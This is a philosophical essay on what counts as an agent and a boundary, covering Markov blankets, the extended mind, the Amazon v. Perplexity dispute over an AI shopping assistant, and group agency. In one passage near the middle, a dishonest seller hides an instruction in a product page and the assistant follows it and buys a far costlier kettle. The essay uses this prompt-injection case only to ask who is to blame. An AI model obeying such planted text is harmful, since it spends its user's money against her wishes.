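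This deals well with the objection that too few systems have blankets, but it makes the problem of the tiles worse. Beck and Ramstead admit that every element has a blanket at every moment and the definition is too broad to be useful by itself. So they add another principle, by which their program looks for the division that gives the simplest description of the system's large-scale behaviour.

Given 200 simulated examples of a flame moving along a fuse, the program usually labelled the flame as the object, with a boundary in front and behind, even though the burning material changed from moment to moment. Sometimes it labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but that description scored worse. In a simulation of particles that form a cell-like structure, it found five objects, including early and late forms of the "membrane" and of the "nucleus".

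A third simulation used Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and knocks one out at the far end. An older method that used fixed blankets always labelled the middle ball as the object. The new program most often labelled whichever balls were moving as the object. In its second most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, a ball that swung out on one side was the object, and a ball that swung out on the other was the environment. Because the balls are alike, one can't tell from these labels which side is acting on the other.

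The program improves on choosing eight particles by hand, and it gives good support to the idea that a thing can have a boundary while its matter changes. However, Beck and Ramstead say that this version can't be relied on for prediction, because it assumes simple linear dynamics. They also don't claim that its labels have any metaphysical significance. In their view, a good label makes what we observe less surprising. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, although Dennett was asking when it helps to treat something as an agent, and Beck and Ramstead are asking when it helps to treat something as an object at all. A flame passes their test even though it does nothing to find more fuse, so passing the test doesn't show that something is an agent.

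### Boundaries for AI systems to respect

In a series of online essays from 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch used Markov blankets for a more practical purpose, to describe the boundaries that an AI system should respect, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a country's border. He defined these boundaries as *directed* Markov blankets, which have a passive part that takes in influence from the environment and an active part that sends influence out.

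Critch's version compares one moment with the next. If we know the present state of the inside and the boundary, knowing the present state of the environment should not help us predict what the inside will do next. Any extra information from the environment is a leak, which he calls infiltration, and a leak in the other direction is exfiltration. Since real boundaries are never perfect, he measures how much they leak. Comparing successive moments also avoids the difficulty with the wall, because we already know the room's present temperature when we predict its next one.

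The proposal is attractive because an AI system might detect a boundary before it knows what the person inside wants. But a measure of leakage cannot distinguish a surgeon from an attacker, since both cut through the skin. It may also fail to register a lie, which reaches a person through the ears as an honest warning does. To tell these cases apart, the AI system would need to know what the person had agreed to and what was true. Someone also has to decide whose boundaries count, since moving one tile in a row wrongs nobody. Critch starts with people and institutions that we already have reason to protect.

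## A notebook used as memory: when a tool is part of the person

Critch's boundaries protect what lies inside a person's skin or garden fence, but a person may need something outside the skin to think. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook, and they argue that the notebook holds some of his beliefs. Bateson had counted a blind man's stick as part of a mind while the man was walking with it. Clark and Chalmers require a more lasting connection, so their version should give a clearer boundary.

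### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button to rotate it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds by mental rotation and about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. They also found that players often press the button to learn whether a shape will fit, not just to put it in place.

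Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates images as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and excluding it merely because it is outside the skull assumes the point in dispute. The general rule is now called the parity principle: if part of the world functions as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process. In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, Chalmers recalls that Clark gave him a short article in March 1995 that already contained the principle and the Tetris example. According to a footnote, the 1998 paper lists Clark first because he believed its thesis more strongly.

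The Tetris example concerns a process. The claim that *beliefs* can lie outside the brain goes further, and Gertler considers it more contentious. A woman called Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's, also hears about it, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the notebook entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

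Clark and Chalmers find it pointlessly complicated to say instead that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. This would add the same extra step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, and nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory.

They list four features that make Otto a clear case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
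2. He can get the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are less sure about the last feature, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or through tampering with their memories.

### Connected to a mind or part of one

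The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. Menary's essay collection *The Extended Mind* (2010) prints the 1998 paper alongside their reply, "Defending the Bounds of Cognition". One of their examples is a thermostat, in which warming air makes a metal strip bend but does not itself bend. They also joke that a pencil must think that two and two make four because a mathematician is holding it.

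*Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency*, a paper on self-tracking devices, makes this mistake. It calls situated cognition a form of cognitive extension, then explains it as the idea that a person's surroundings *affect* their thinking, which hardly anyone denies.

Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is not only connected to its user but also plays the same role as a memory. Adams and Aizawa also deny that it plays this role. They hold that thinking involves representations whose meaning doesn't depend on convention, while ink on a page means something only because people agree on how to read it. Clark replied with imaginary Martians whose brains store exact images of the pages they have read. We would probably count those images as memories, although the words in them depend on convention for their meaning. The example shows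 that a memory can contain conventional symbols, but the Martian's brain also stores and retrieves the image by itself, which the notebook cannot do.

Robert Rupert, another philosopher, compared the notebook with what psychologists have found about human memory. People who have learned a list of word pairs find it harder to learn a second list that gives the same words new partners. They also remember a pair better if they made up the link between the words themselves. A notebook shows neither effect. Otto can cross out an old address and write down a new one without the old one interfering.

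A defender can reply that these are minor details. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory has only a slow and limited link to the rest of her brain, and they say that she still believes what she can retrieve. That seems right, but if "memory" covers both Lucy's case and the notebook, it means little more than stored information that someone uses, which is too broad a category for psychologists who study forgetting.

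Rupert defends what he calls the embedded view, on which thinking takes place inside the organism but depends heavily on things outside it, often in ways we fail to notice. This view is consistent with every fact about Otto and Tetris. It also suits the study of how one person learns and ages, because the organism persists while its tools change. Clark and Chalmers's strongest reply appeals to simplicity, since counting the notebook entry as a belief explains Otto's walk in fewer steps. But to explain what happens when Otto misreads his handwriting or cannot read in the dark, we have to mention the notebook separately anyway.

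The parity principle cannot decide between the two views, because it also works in reverse. Someone who thinks notebooks are not cognitive could say the same of any part of the brain that worked exactly like a notebook. The dispute is then about which similarities matter, and the embedded view gives the better answer for psychology.

### How far the mind would spread

A critic will ask why a library or the internet can't hold a person's beliefs if a notebook can. Clark and Chalmers answer with their four features. In 1998 they expected the internet to lack several of these, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many people with a smartphone now fit that description. They also allow beliefs to extend into other people, so a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about which meals he likes. They say that borderline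 cases may have no definite answer.

The fourth feature, past acceptance, rules out the most cases, but it is also the one they doubt. Without it, a student who consults an online encyclopedia about everything and trusts all of it would already believe millions of sentences she has never read. Requiring past acceptance excludes nearly all of those sentences, but it also excludes some ordinary beliefs, because people pick up many facts, such as which of their colleagues is left-handed, without ever consciously accepting them.

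The theory therefore does better than Bateson's on the boundary test, because it can include Otto's notebook and exclude the encyclopedia. But it does this only by setting a condition for external beliefs that internal beliefs often fail.

### Someone changes the address

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with, but do not answer. Suppose Otto has promised to meet his sister at the museum. During the night his nephew rubs out "53rd" and writes "51st" in a good imitation of Otto's handwriting. In the morning Otto reads the entry and walks to 51st Street, where there is no museum, and his sister waits for two hours.

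Davidson's account easily describes what Otto did. He walked to 51st Street intentionally, because he wanted to reach the museum and believed it was there, and he missed his sister unintentionally. Supporters and critics of the extended mind can agree about this, because the false address was in Otto's head as well as his notebook by the time he set out.

The accounts differ on what the nephew did to Otto. If the first three features are enough for a belief, the nephew changed Otto's mind while he slept, without telling him anything he could have doubted. If belief also requires past acceptance, the nephew removed a true belief and left a sentence that Otto would mistake for his own. On the embedded view, Otto had no belief about the address overnight, so the nephew only corrupted a source Otto was going to use.

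In each version the nephew is to blame. Otto had no reason to suspect the entry, and he had taken more trouble than most people do to get the address right. Clark and Chalmers's own example of Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto, but some time ago he wrote "51st" by mistake. He would take the same walk for the same reason, but if he had been careless, his sister could fairly be annoyed with him. The two men may have the same belief in the same place, but the entry got there in different ways. Knowing where a belief is located therefore does not settle who is to blame for acting on it.

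The extended mind thesis also doesn't settle who acted. The philosopher Wheeler states it as the claim that the physical mechanisms of mind sometimes extend beyond skull and skin. One can accept that claim and still ask whether the agent is Otto or Otto plus his notebook.

Clark and Chalmers choose the larger system. They argue that a person's standing beliefs are part of who the person is, and that some of Otto's are in the notebook. Leaving those out, they say, would reduce the self to whatever is passing through the mind at the moment. But Olson's objection applies here, because Otto may keep a belief in his notebook as people keep savings in a bank, without being partly there himself. The 1998 paper does not rule this out.

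The forged entry gives a reason to count Otto alone as the agent. If the agent includes the notebook, then one part of the agent misled another, and the agent missed the appointment because of a fault in itself. Otto's sister would find that account strange, because her nephew deceived Otto, and nobody can deceive a notebook. Otto could also have crossed out the forgery if he had passed a poster with the correct address, whereas the notebook has no means of correcting Otto.

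Clark has answered a similar objection, that the brain always has final control over what a person does. He replied that the same reasoning would exclude most of the brain from the mind, since perhaps only the frontal lobes have final control there. His reply works against using control to decide what belongs to a mind, but it works less well against the smaller agent, which is the whole living Otto without his notebook. Otto's hands and memory belong to him, even when they don't control what he does, because his body maintains them. His body doesn't maintain the notebook, which would last for years in a drawer without him, as the axe would without the woodcutter.

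A violinist cannot play without a violin, but we readily say that the violinist is the one who plays. This weakens an argument a defender could make about Otto, that the ability to keep an appointment seems to belong to him and his notebook together because he cannot keep one without it.

### Blaming the pair and injuring the person

In "Beyond the Skin Bag" (2009), the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson argues that an agent can include more than a person. He reasons that moral responsibility for an act lies with whatever carried it out. Many acts need people and equipment together, so he attributes them to an "extended agency" and holds that the people and equipment are jointly responsible.

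This has a practical advantage, because a hospital that blames only the nurse for a wrong dose may never examine the pump. But the pump's causal responsibility is reason enough to examine it. Moral responsibility is harder to share. If Otto and his notebook jointly missed the appointment, responsibility falls on a man who did nothing wrong and an object that can't apologise. Hanson could enlarge the agency to include the nephew, but to blame the nephew we would have to separate him from Otto again.

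Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. In 2016 the philosophers J. Adam Carter and S. Orestis Palermos argued that if cognition extends beyond the body, law and ethics should treat intentional damage to a properly integrated device as a personal assault.

Their proposal explains why burning Otto's notebook is much worse than burning a new one of the same price, but so does his dependence on it. Stealing a wheelchair is worse than stealing an equally expensive bicycle, whether or not the wheelchair is part of its owner.

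We can separate the two explanations with a case in which the victim's dependence makes no difference. Suppose the nephew changes the address while Otto is asleep and restores it an hour later, before Otto wakes. Now suppose someone uses a painless device to alter Inga's memory of the address and restores it an hour later. Inga has suffered a serious violation even if she never finds out. If the notebook is part of Otto in the same sense that Inga's memory is part of her, then Otto has suffered a serious violation too. Many people would say only that the nephew should not have touched his uncle's notebook, and if they are right, the extended view overstates the offence. Carter and Palermos could answer that people underestimate the offence because notebooks are so familiar.

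### A tool that acts for its user

A notebook contains only what somebody has written in it, but newer tools can produce new material. Clark welcomes them in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems out of biological and other resources. He gives the example of human players of the board game Go, who began to make more original moves after programs surpassed them. He also thinks people must learn when to trust such tools, whereas Otto trusted his notebook automatically.

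Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* for cases between "intended" and "extended". For example, a writer who accepts a sentence suggested by a program did not plan it, but she did more than consult a record. She can reject the suggestion before it has any effect, whereas an assistant that places orders may not give her that chance.

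A dispute over one of these assistants reached a United States appeals court in 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. Judge Smith (2026) writes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's store. Smith adds that only the browser on the user's own computer exchanges data with Amazon, citing a brief supporting Perplexity from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and four other organisations.

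In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents openly. Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant goes shopping.

Perplexity answered that the user does. It compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout, and argued that the software has no intent apart from what the user directs. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so its actions are Perplexity's. Both companies treated the Assistant as someone's tool, and neither claimed that the user and the software form a single agent. Stockopedia reported that at the June hearing, one judge suggested the user might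 be handing Perplexity a key, and another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The courts have changed direction more than once:

- In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the Assistant from customers' accounts while the case continued. As JOLT Digest explains, she distinguished the user's consent from Amazon's, and Amazon had withdrawn its own. The appeals court soon suspended her order.
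- On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. It held that the user accesses the store with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law.
- On 10 September the same court left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
- On 1 December a federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported.

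Smith reasoned that the federal law applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool, so the remaining question was whose tool it was. He also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. His reasoning resembles Davidson's description of the man at the light switch, who acts through wiring that is not part of him. It does not support the extended view, because the court identified the user as the only agent and treated the software as separate from her.

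The ruling is narrow, though. Smith left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one gaining access, and whether it might have to pay for harm the Assistant causes. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since alleged that Perplexity's own servers contradict what the company told the appeals court. Amazon has also turned to contract law. When it blocked Muse, a rival assistant from Meta, it told shoppers that an unauthorised agent breaches conditions they themselves have accepted, which would put the user in breach if she is the one who enters the store.

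### Whether the assistant meets the four conditions

A shopping assistant resembles Otto's notebook in some respects, but how closely depends on the user.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Comet's Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes, he carries it everywhere | Only for someone who rarely shops without it |
| Easy access | Yes | Usually, but Perplexity's servers must respond and the store must admit it |
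| Automatic trust | Yes | Only for someone who lets it buy without checking |
| Past acceptance | Yes, he wrote the entries | Yes for a saved address, no for a product that it has just chosen |

Clark and Chalmers allow for occasional interruptions, since Otto can't read his notebook in the shower and Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep. If the Assistant permanently loses access to a memory store, that is a more serious obstacle, and one the museum can't create for Otto because it has no way to close his notebook.

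Another problem is that Clark and Chalmers require only that a person trust the source, whether or not it deserves that trust. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes a lawsuit in which users allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit, even after they have switched off access to their browsing history. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, a user who doesn't know about the alleged transmissions has a better claim to an extended mind than one who has read the complaint and become suspicious.

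The Assistant clearly fails the condition of past acceptance when it selects a product, because a customer who asks for a cheap kettle has accepted the goal but not the particular kettle. The four conditions were a test for beliefs, and we cannot use them to decide when a device's action counts as its owner's.

Suppose a dishonest seller hides an instruction in a product page, much as the nephew forged the entry in Otto's notebook, and the Assistant follows it and orders a kettle that costs ten times as much. The nephew's trick worked through Otto's own decision to walk after he read the false address, but the customer makes no decision about the expensive kettle. On Smith's reasoning, she entered the store herself when she sent the Assistant there, but it would be odd to say that she chose to spend the money. The seller is to blame, as the nephew was. Perplexity may share the blame if it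 knew of such tricks and did little to prevent them, and so may a customer who ignored a clear warning to check her orders.

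## A ship's crew fixing its position: when a group acts

Otto's case involves one person and a notebook, but bringing a large ship into harbour takes several people, who may together work out something that none of them works out alone. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) describes a navigation team he observed on an American naval ship in the 1980s. He moves the boundary of what he studies "beyond the skin of the individual person" and treats the whole team as a system that thinks and computes. Researchers call this distributed cognition, meaning thinking spread across several people and their tools.

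### How a bearing becomes a position

The ship was a helicopter carrier to which Hutchins gives the pseudonym *Palau*. A bearing is the direction of a landmark, measured as an angle from north. If the crew know the bearing of a lighthouse, they can draw a line through the lighthouse on the chart, and the ship must be somewhere on that line. A second bearing gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. A third line serves as a check, because small errors make the three lines form a triangle instead of meeting at a point, and a large triangle is a sign of a large error.

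Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, set out the routine, which involves up to ten people and usually starts again every three minutes:

1. On a signal over the intercom, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks through an alidade, a sighting device with a scale that shows the bearing.
2. They report the numbers to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
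3. The plotter sets each number on a kind of protractor and draws the lines on the chart.
4. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and his assistant supervise and interpret the results.

The sailor at the alidade has to recognise a lighthouse and read a scale, but he doesn't need to know where the ship is. The plotter knows the ship's position without having looked at the lighthouse. Even the senior members, who have done most of the jobs themselves, are never aware of everything going on.

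Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, was struck by Hutchins's argument that a chart or protractor replaces a hard task with an easier one rather than strengthening any of its user's existing abilities. A geometry problem, for example, becomes a matter of lining up a ruler. Latour concluded that it makes no sense for any one sailor to say "I compute".

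The team also has some protection against its members' mistakes. In a report on navigation errors, Hutchins and his colleagues note that sailors start with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and are promoted through the jobs in the same order that information passes through them. The plotter has therefore usually been a bearing taker and knows what a plausible bearing sounds like. According to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of one of Hutchins's earlier papers, people often help with one another's tasks, so the real division of labour is little like the official one.

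### When the gyrocompass failed

A gyrocompass finds true north, so the alidade normally shows a bearing that the plotter can draw straight onto the chart. One day the *Palau* was entering San Diego harbour at about ten knots when it lost steam pressure. The ship lost power and then its gyrocompass, and the crew needed 25 minutes to bring it safely to anchor. The sailors at the alidades could now measure only the angle between the ship's bow and each landmark. Someone had to convert that angle into a true bearing:

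true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

The compass heading comes from a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's iron, and variation for the difference between magnetic north and true north. For example, if the compass reads 30 degrees, the corrections add 2 and 14 degrees, and the lighthouse is 100 degrees clockwise from the bow, then the lighthouse's true bearing is 146 degrees.

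The order of the additions matters when there are three landmarks and very little time. Adding all four numbers separately for each landmark takes nine additions. But the first three numbers are the same for every landmark sighted at the same moment, so adding them once and then adding each relative bearing to their sum takes only five.

The crew had no procedure for dividing up this work. They began with a rather chaotic search, in which the order of the additions and the person doing them kept changing. They computed 66 lines, and a stable routine had emerged by about halfway through. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, observes that the final arrangement looks like one a good designer would have produced. Some of it came from conscious reflection, but the division of the arithmetic arose because each man adjusted to what he received from the others and what they seemed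 to need from him. Hutchins concludes that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself" before any of its members discovered it.

This is good evidence of self-organisation in a group solving a problem, and Hutchins worked from recordings of what the men said rather than from their memories. But it is one incident in one crew, and the men started with a great deal of order they had not created, including the chart, their ranks and the formula.

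Hutchins's conclusion goes further than the evidence. People taking the shortest way across a lawn may wear a path that none of them planned, but we wouldn't say that the lawn or the crowd discovered the route. The crew is more like a discoverer than the walkers are, because its members were trying to solve a shared problem and later learned what their solution was. Still, we can describe all of this by saying that several people solved a problem together before any of them could have explained how.

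### Whose position is it?

The statistician Shalizi, in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, finds nothing in the book that orthodox psychologists could not accept. They think of a mind as something in one person's head that processes information, and they can treat the rest of the crew as part of each sailor's surroundings. Shalizi points out that one person could fix the ship's position alone, given enough time. In his view, the chart is a drawing that the quartermaster in charge looks at, not the ship's own representation of where it is. The team also differs from a brain, because everything the team represents can be found with some particular person, whereas we cannot assign a thought to any particular neuron.

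Shalizi is right about the chart, but his objection does not make the team unimportant. Hutchins holds that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from those of their members, and he tested the idea with computer simulations of communicating networks. More communication did not always help. If members influence each other before they have looked at the evidence separately, they can all settle on the same mistake. Someone who examined each member alone would miss this, because it depends on how the group is organised.

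A group can have such properties without being an agent. The navigation team passes the boundary test fairly well, since we can list who is on duty and which instruments they use. It does worse on the source and goal tests. The team reports where the ship is, but the conning officer is responsible for the ship's movements, and the Navy decided that the ship should enter the harbour. Even when the crew reorganised itself, the men were trying to continue their existing task of producing positions. The team is therefore more like a sense organ than an animal. A group that decides for itself what to do would be a better candidate for agency.

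### Three votes that do not add up

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents. They define an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. A group can have these if its members set up the right procedures. Their main argument starts from a problem with voting they call the discursive dilemma.

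Suppose three members of a harbour board must decide whether to admit a ship. They agree that it should enter only if the channel is deep enough (*p*) and the wind is light enough (*q*).

| Member | Deep enough (*p*) | Light enough (*q*) | Both (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but most members accept *p*, most accept *q*, and most reject "*p* and *q*". If the board adopted all three results, it would contradict itself.

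A different voting threshold would not solve the problem. Suppose the board must apply the same rule to every proposition, count every member equally, and accept either the proposition or its negation in each case. Its decisions then depend only on how many members agree. Two members accept each of *p*, *q* and "not both", while one member accepts each of the opposites, "not *p*", "not *q*" and "both". Under any such rule, the board must accept either what two members support or what only one supports. In the first case it accepts *p*, *q* and "not both", and in the second it accepts "not *p*", "not *q*" and "both". Both sets are contradictory. List and Pettit proved a more general version of this result in 2002.

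The board can avoid contradicting itself by voting on only some of the questions. It could vote on the depth and the wind and draw the conclusion from those votes, but then it would admit the ship although two of its three members think it should not. Or it could vote only on whether to admit the ship. It would then keep the ship out but be unable to explain why, because a majority thinks the channel is deep enough and a majority thinks the wind is light enough. The same problem can arise over several months. If the board ruled on the channel in March and on the wind in April, it may have to choose between those rulings and its members' present opinion when a ship arrives in May.

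List and Pettit conclude that, to be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a judgment that most of its members reject, and in that sense it has a mind of its own. They don't suppose that anything exists beyond the members and their arrangements. The members' opinions on all the questions, together with the procedure, still determine what the group thinks. But we can't work out the group's view on one question from the members' views on that question alone.

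Consistency alone does not make the board an agent. Anna, Ben and Carla have each decided to follow a rule, and a spreadsheet could apply it for them. But the board also acts on its conclusions and may have to revise them when they conflict. Treating it as an agent also helps to predict what it will do. A captain who wants to know whether the board will admit his ship would make the wrong prediction if he asked each member that question and counted the answers. He would do better to ask what the board has already ruled.

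The argument applies less well to a warship. If the captain decides every question himself, the ship's decisions are consistent because they are his, and explaining that consistency does not require a second mind. Both kinds of group can be well organised, but the dilemma arises only where several people have a say.

### When a group deserves blame

List and Pettit hold that a group agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

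- It faces a choice that matters morally, because it could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge its options.
- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

The third condition, control, is the hardest for a group to meet because groups act only through people. If Anna signs a board's order admitting a ship, she seems to control what happens. List and Pettit reply that the board can also have control if it has arranged for someone else to sign had Anna been ill. Both can have control at once, so blaming a group does not excuse the person who acted for it.

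Pettit uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, and captains had earlier asked in vain for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. A prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed in 1990 because the law required that some senior individual be guilty, and the evidence against each was too weak.

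The company seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions. It faced a choice about safety, its captains had supplied the evidence, and it could have paid for the lights. One could still blame only the managers who refused. But Pettit worries that a company may organise itself so that each person has a reasonable excuse even though the whole runs badly. Holding the company responsible gives its members a reason to change how it works. That is a strong argument for penalties, but a legislature could penalise companies for this purpose without believing that they have minds.

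The navigation team would rarely meet the conditions by itself. If it reports the wrong position because a sailor misread his scale, we can blame him for carelessness, or the Navy for training him badly. Blaming the team is plausible only if its members had some say over their methods and knew the methods were unsafe.

### Swarms, colonies and countries

List and Pettit look at what a group can judge and do, while the enactive school asks whether the group maintains itself. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, apply three conditions that a swimming bacterium can meet: individuality, asymmetry and normativity. They reserve the term "collective agency" for an agent whose parts are also agents. A set of trading programs wouldn't qualify if neither the programs nor the set had needs of their own.

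A flock of birds doesn't qualify either. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds simulated realistic flocks by making each bird avoid collisions, match its neighbours' speed and direction, and stay near the centre of the group. Stapleton and Froese think such a flock may count as an individual and probably moves itself, but they deny that it has norms. Whether there is a flock at all depends on whether the birds follow the rules, so the flock cannot be doing badly and take steps to recover.

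An ant colony can be a collective agent. Its food stores and temperature must stay within limits, and the ants respond when these change. Chemical markers distinguish members from strangers, and guards sometimes die keeping intruders out. Stapleton and Froese consider the colony the clearest example of a collective agent. They are less sure that the human body is one, because its cells may have too little independence left to be agents themselves. The body can even make some of its cells destroy themselves.

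If Stapleton and Froese are right, a group can fail to be a collective agent by binding its members too loosely or too tightly. They accept that a country has its own norms and its own dealings with other countries, but they are glad that it falls short of being an organism. They cite Di Paolo's warning against taking the ideal of a superorganism too far, because giving an institution more agency may leave people with less freedom.

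By these standards, the crew of the *Palau* is a mixed case. It adapted to the loss of its compass as a living thing might adapt to an injury. But its members could survive without the team, unlike the parts of a cell, which would break down without the cell. The norm that guided their recovery was the safety of the ship, which the men had their own reasons to care about.

Stapleton and Froese also ask whether a collective agent has a point of view. In an experiment by Froese and colleagues, two people in separate places each moved an invisible marker along a line and felt a touch whenever it met something. They had to find each other and click, without clicking on a fixed object or an unresponsive copy of their partner's movements. Most pairs succeeded in more than half of their 15 trials. When both people clicked correctly, they often did so within a few seconds of each other, and they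 were much more likely to report a very clear sense of the other person's presence.

Stapleton and Froese see this as evidence of a shared perspective, but not of a new subject of experience, because each person kept their own point of view. They suggest that a subject needs a system for monitoring and regulating its own inner processes, which in animals runs through one physical body. So a colony could be an agent without having any experience.

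### Agency through a living member

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) defends a broader enactive view. She argues that some groups, and some pairs of a person and a machine, are autonomous agents even though they are not themselves alive. They meet the three conditions through their living members.

On Tomczyk's account, Otto and his notebook become a single system when each continually affects the other. The system draws its own boundary because Otto starts using the notebook, it is the source of its actions because he begins them, and it has a norm because he wants something. She accepts that the human supplies all of this, but holds that it doesn't matter where in the system initiative and control are located, because the processes that carry out the task run through the whole system.

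This makes the conditions much easier to meet. A hiker and her boots affect each other with every step, and she wears them to reach places she could not reach barefoot. If the hiker's goals are enough to make the pair an agent, almost anything a person uses can become part of an agent. It is simpler to say that the hiker meets the conditions and the boots help her.

Tomczyk appeals to the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins, who returned to the example of the cat that warms her kitten. If we treat the two as one system instead of asking which of them acts, the movement comes from inside the system, and the pair seems to meet all three conditions. Tomczyk concludes that the observer's interests help determine which system counts. That may be a sensible way to choose a research subject, but it makes the answer depend on the observer, which the condition of individuality was meant to prevent.

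To defend her case for groups, she has to answer the systems theorist John Mingers. He argues that a cell makes its own parts, but a group does not make its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid this problem by treating messages rather than people as the parts of a social system, with each message giving rise to others. Mingers replied that Luhmann never explains how people produce the messages. His reply seems right, because an order on the bridge leads to an answer only if somebody hears it and decides to speak.

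Tomczyk also draws on the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass, who argues that groups have causal powers that their members lack. A queue, for example, can make a newcomer go to the back, which no single person in it could do. The power is real, but Tomczyk grants that it is hard to ascribe a goal to a queue. Her case is stronger for groups that people form for a purpose and that make and enforce their own rules, and here her view is close to List and Pettit's.

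She is much more cautious about responsibility. She thinks intention and responsibility belong to the human being, the only part of the pair that can reflect. So if Otto's notebook misleads him, the larger agent they form is not responsible. Her view separates acting from being responsible, so the larger agent does little to help us decide whom to blame.

### When almost everything is an agent

Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, go much further. They describe the world as a network of reactions, and they define an agent as something that a reaction needs but leaves unchanged:

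A + X → A + Y

Here A is the agent, and it turns condition X into condition Y. Both a catalyst in a chemical reaction and a dog eating a piece of meat fit this description. The agent's goals are the states that its actions tend to lead to and that it returns to after a disturbance.

Networks of reactions can form larger agents, which Heylighen and Beigi call super-agents. To do so, a network must produce no new kinds of component and must replace all the components it uses up. In their simplified model of the Earth, plants take in carbon dioxide and minerals and give off oxygen. Animals eat the plants and breathe the oxygen, and bacteria turn the waste of both back into minerals and carbon dioxide, so the network keeps itself going. They argue that people in a social network pass challenges on to one another in a similar way, and that the resulting thought does not take place in any one brain.

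Heylighen and Beigi defend this by extending Dennett's intentional stance to everything. Nobody can calculate the exact path of a ball down a hill covered in stones and trees, but we can predict where it will probably stop by supposing it wants to reach the bottom. The prediction is good, but gravity and friction are enough to explain why, so the ball doesn't need a goal, just as the marble in a bowl didn't.

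Their definition also gives strange results on the *Palau*. The alidade is needed to turn a view of a lighthouse into a number and is unchanged afterwards, so it counts as an agent, and so does the chart table. Heylighen and Beigi could accept this, because they think agents differ enormously in complexity and they care more about useful descriptions than about whether a stone really has a mind. But people usually ask who the agent was to distinguish the sailor who took the bearing from the device he used, and a definition that covers both cannot help them do that.

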